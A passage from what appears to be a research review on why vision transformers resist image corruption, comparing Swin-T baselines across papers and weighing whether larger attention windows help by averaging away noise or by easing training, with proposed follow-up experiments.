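Differences between the papers also limit the comparison. Bai, Yuan and colleagues list an mCE of 58.0 for the unmodified Swin-T, Qian and colleagues list 60.7, and *A ConvNet for the 2020s* lists 62.0. This spread is as large as the effect of HAT and more than four times that of the module, so each method can safely be compared only with its own baseline. A better experiment would train one transformer on the same data with ω fixed at several values below and above zero. If filtering protects the network, error on noisy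 images should rise with the ratio of noise to signal left in its features.

### Attention windows of different sizes

Park and Kim changed how far attention can average but kept the training data the same. Their CIFAR-100 transformer was more robust to corruption with 5 by 5 windows than with 3 by 3 windows, and its error on clean images was similar. They also trained a version in which every token attends to the full 8 by 8 grid of tokens, where a token covers 4 by 4 pixels. They give no numbers in the text for the difference in robustness and do not say how robust the 8 by 8 version was.

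A larger window can average away more noise. If the weights within a window are equal and the noise in each token is independent, a 3 by 3 window leaves 11% of the noise variance, a 5 by 5 window 4% and the full grid 1.6%. These are the lowest possible values. Even with a large window, attention can put nearly all of a token's weight on the token itself, so window size sets only an upper limit on filtering. The model that Dovonon and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 became less smooth with depth, so it is risky to assume strong filtering on this dataset.

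Besides removing noise, a larger window lets a token draw on 20 by 20 pixels instead of 12 by 12. This is a large difference in an image only 32 pixels wide, and it could help when a corruption hides part of an object. The model with the 5 by 5 window also fitted the training data better than either alternative. Its loss had fewer directions of negative curvature, and Park and Kim regard negative curvature as an obstacle to training.

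The missing result for the full 8 by 8 grid would help to separate these explanations. If averaging over more tokens protects the network, the 8 by 8 version should resist noise at least as well as the 5 by 5 version, provided its attention does spread over more tokens. If easier training is the reason, the 5 by 5 version should remain the most robust. Fixed weights would remove the uncertainty about how widely attention spreads. Park and Kim cite work in which plain average pooling replaced the attention layers of a vision transformer. Training such a network with several pooling widths and testing it on each type of noise would show what averaging achieves without attention.
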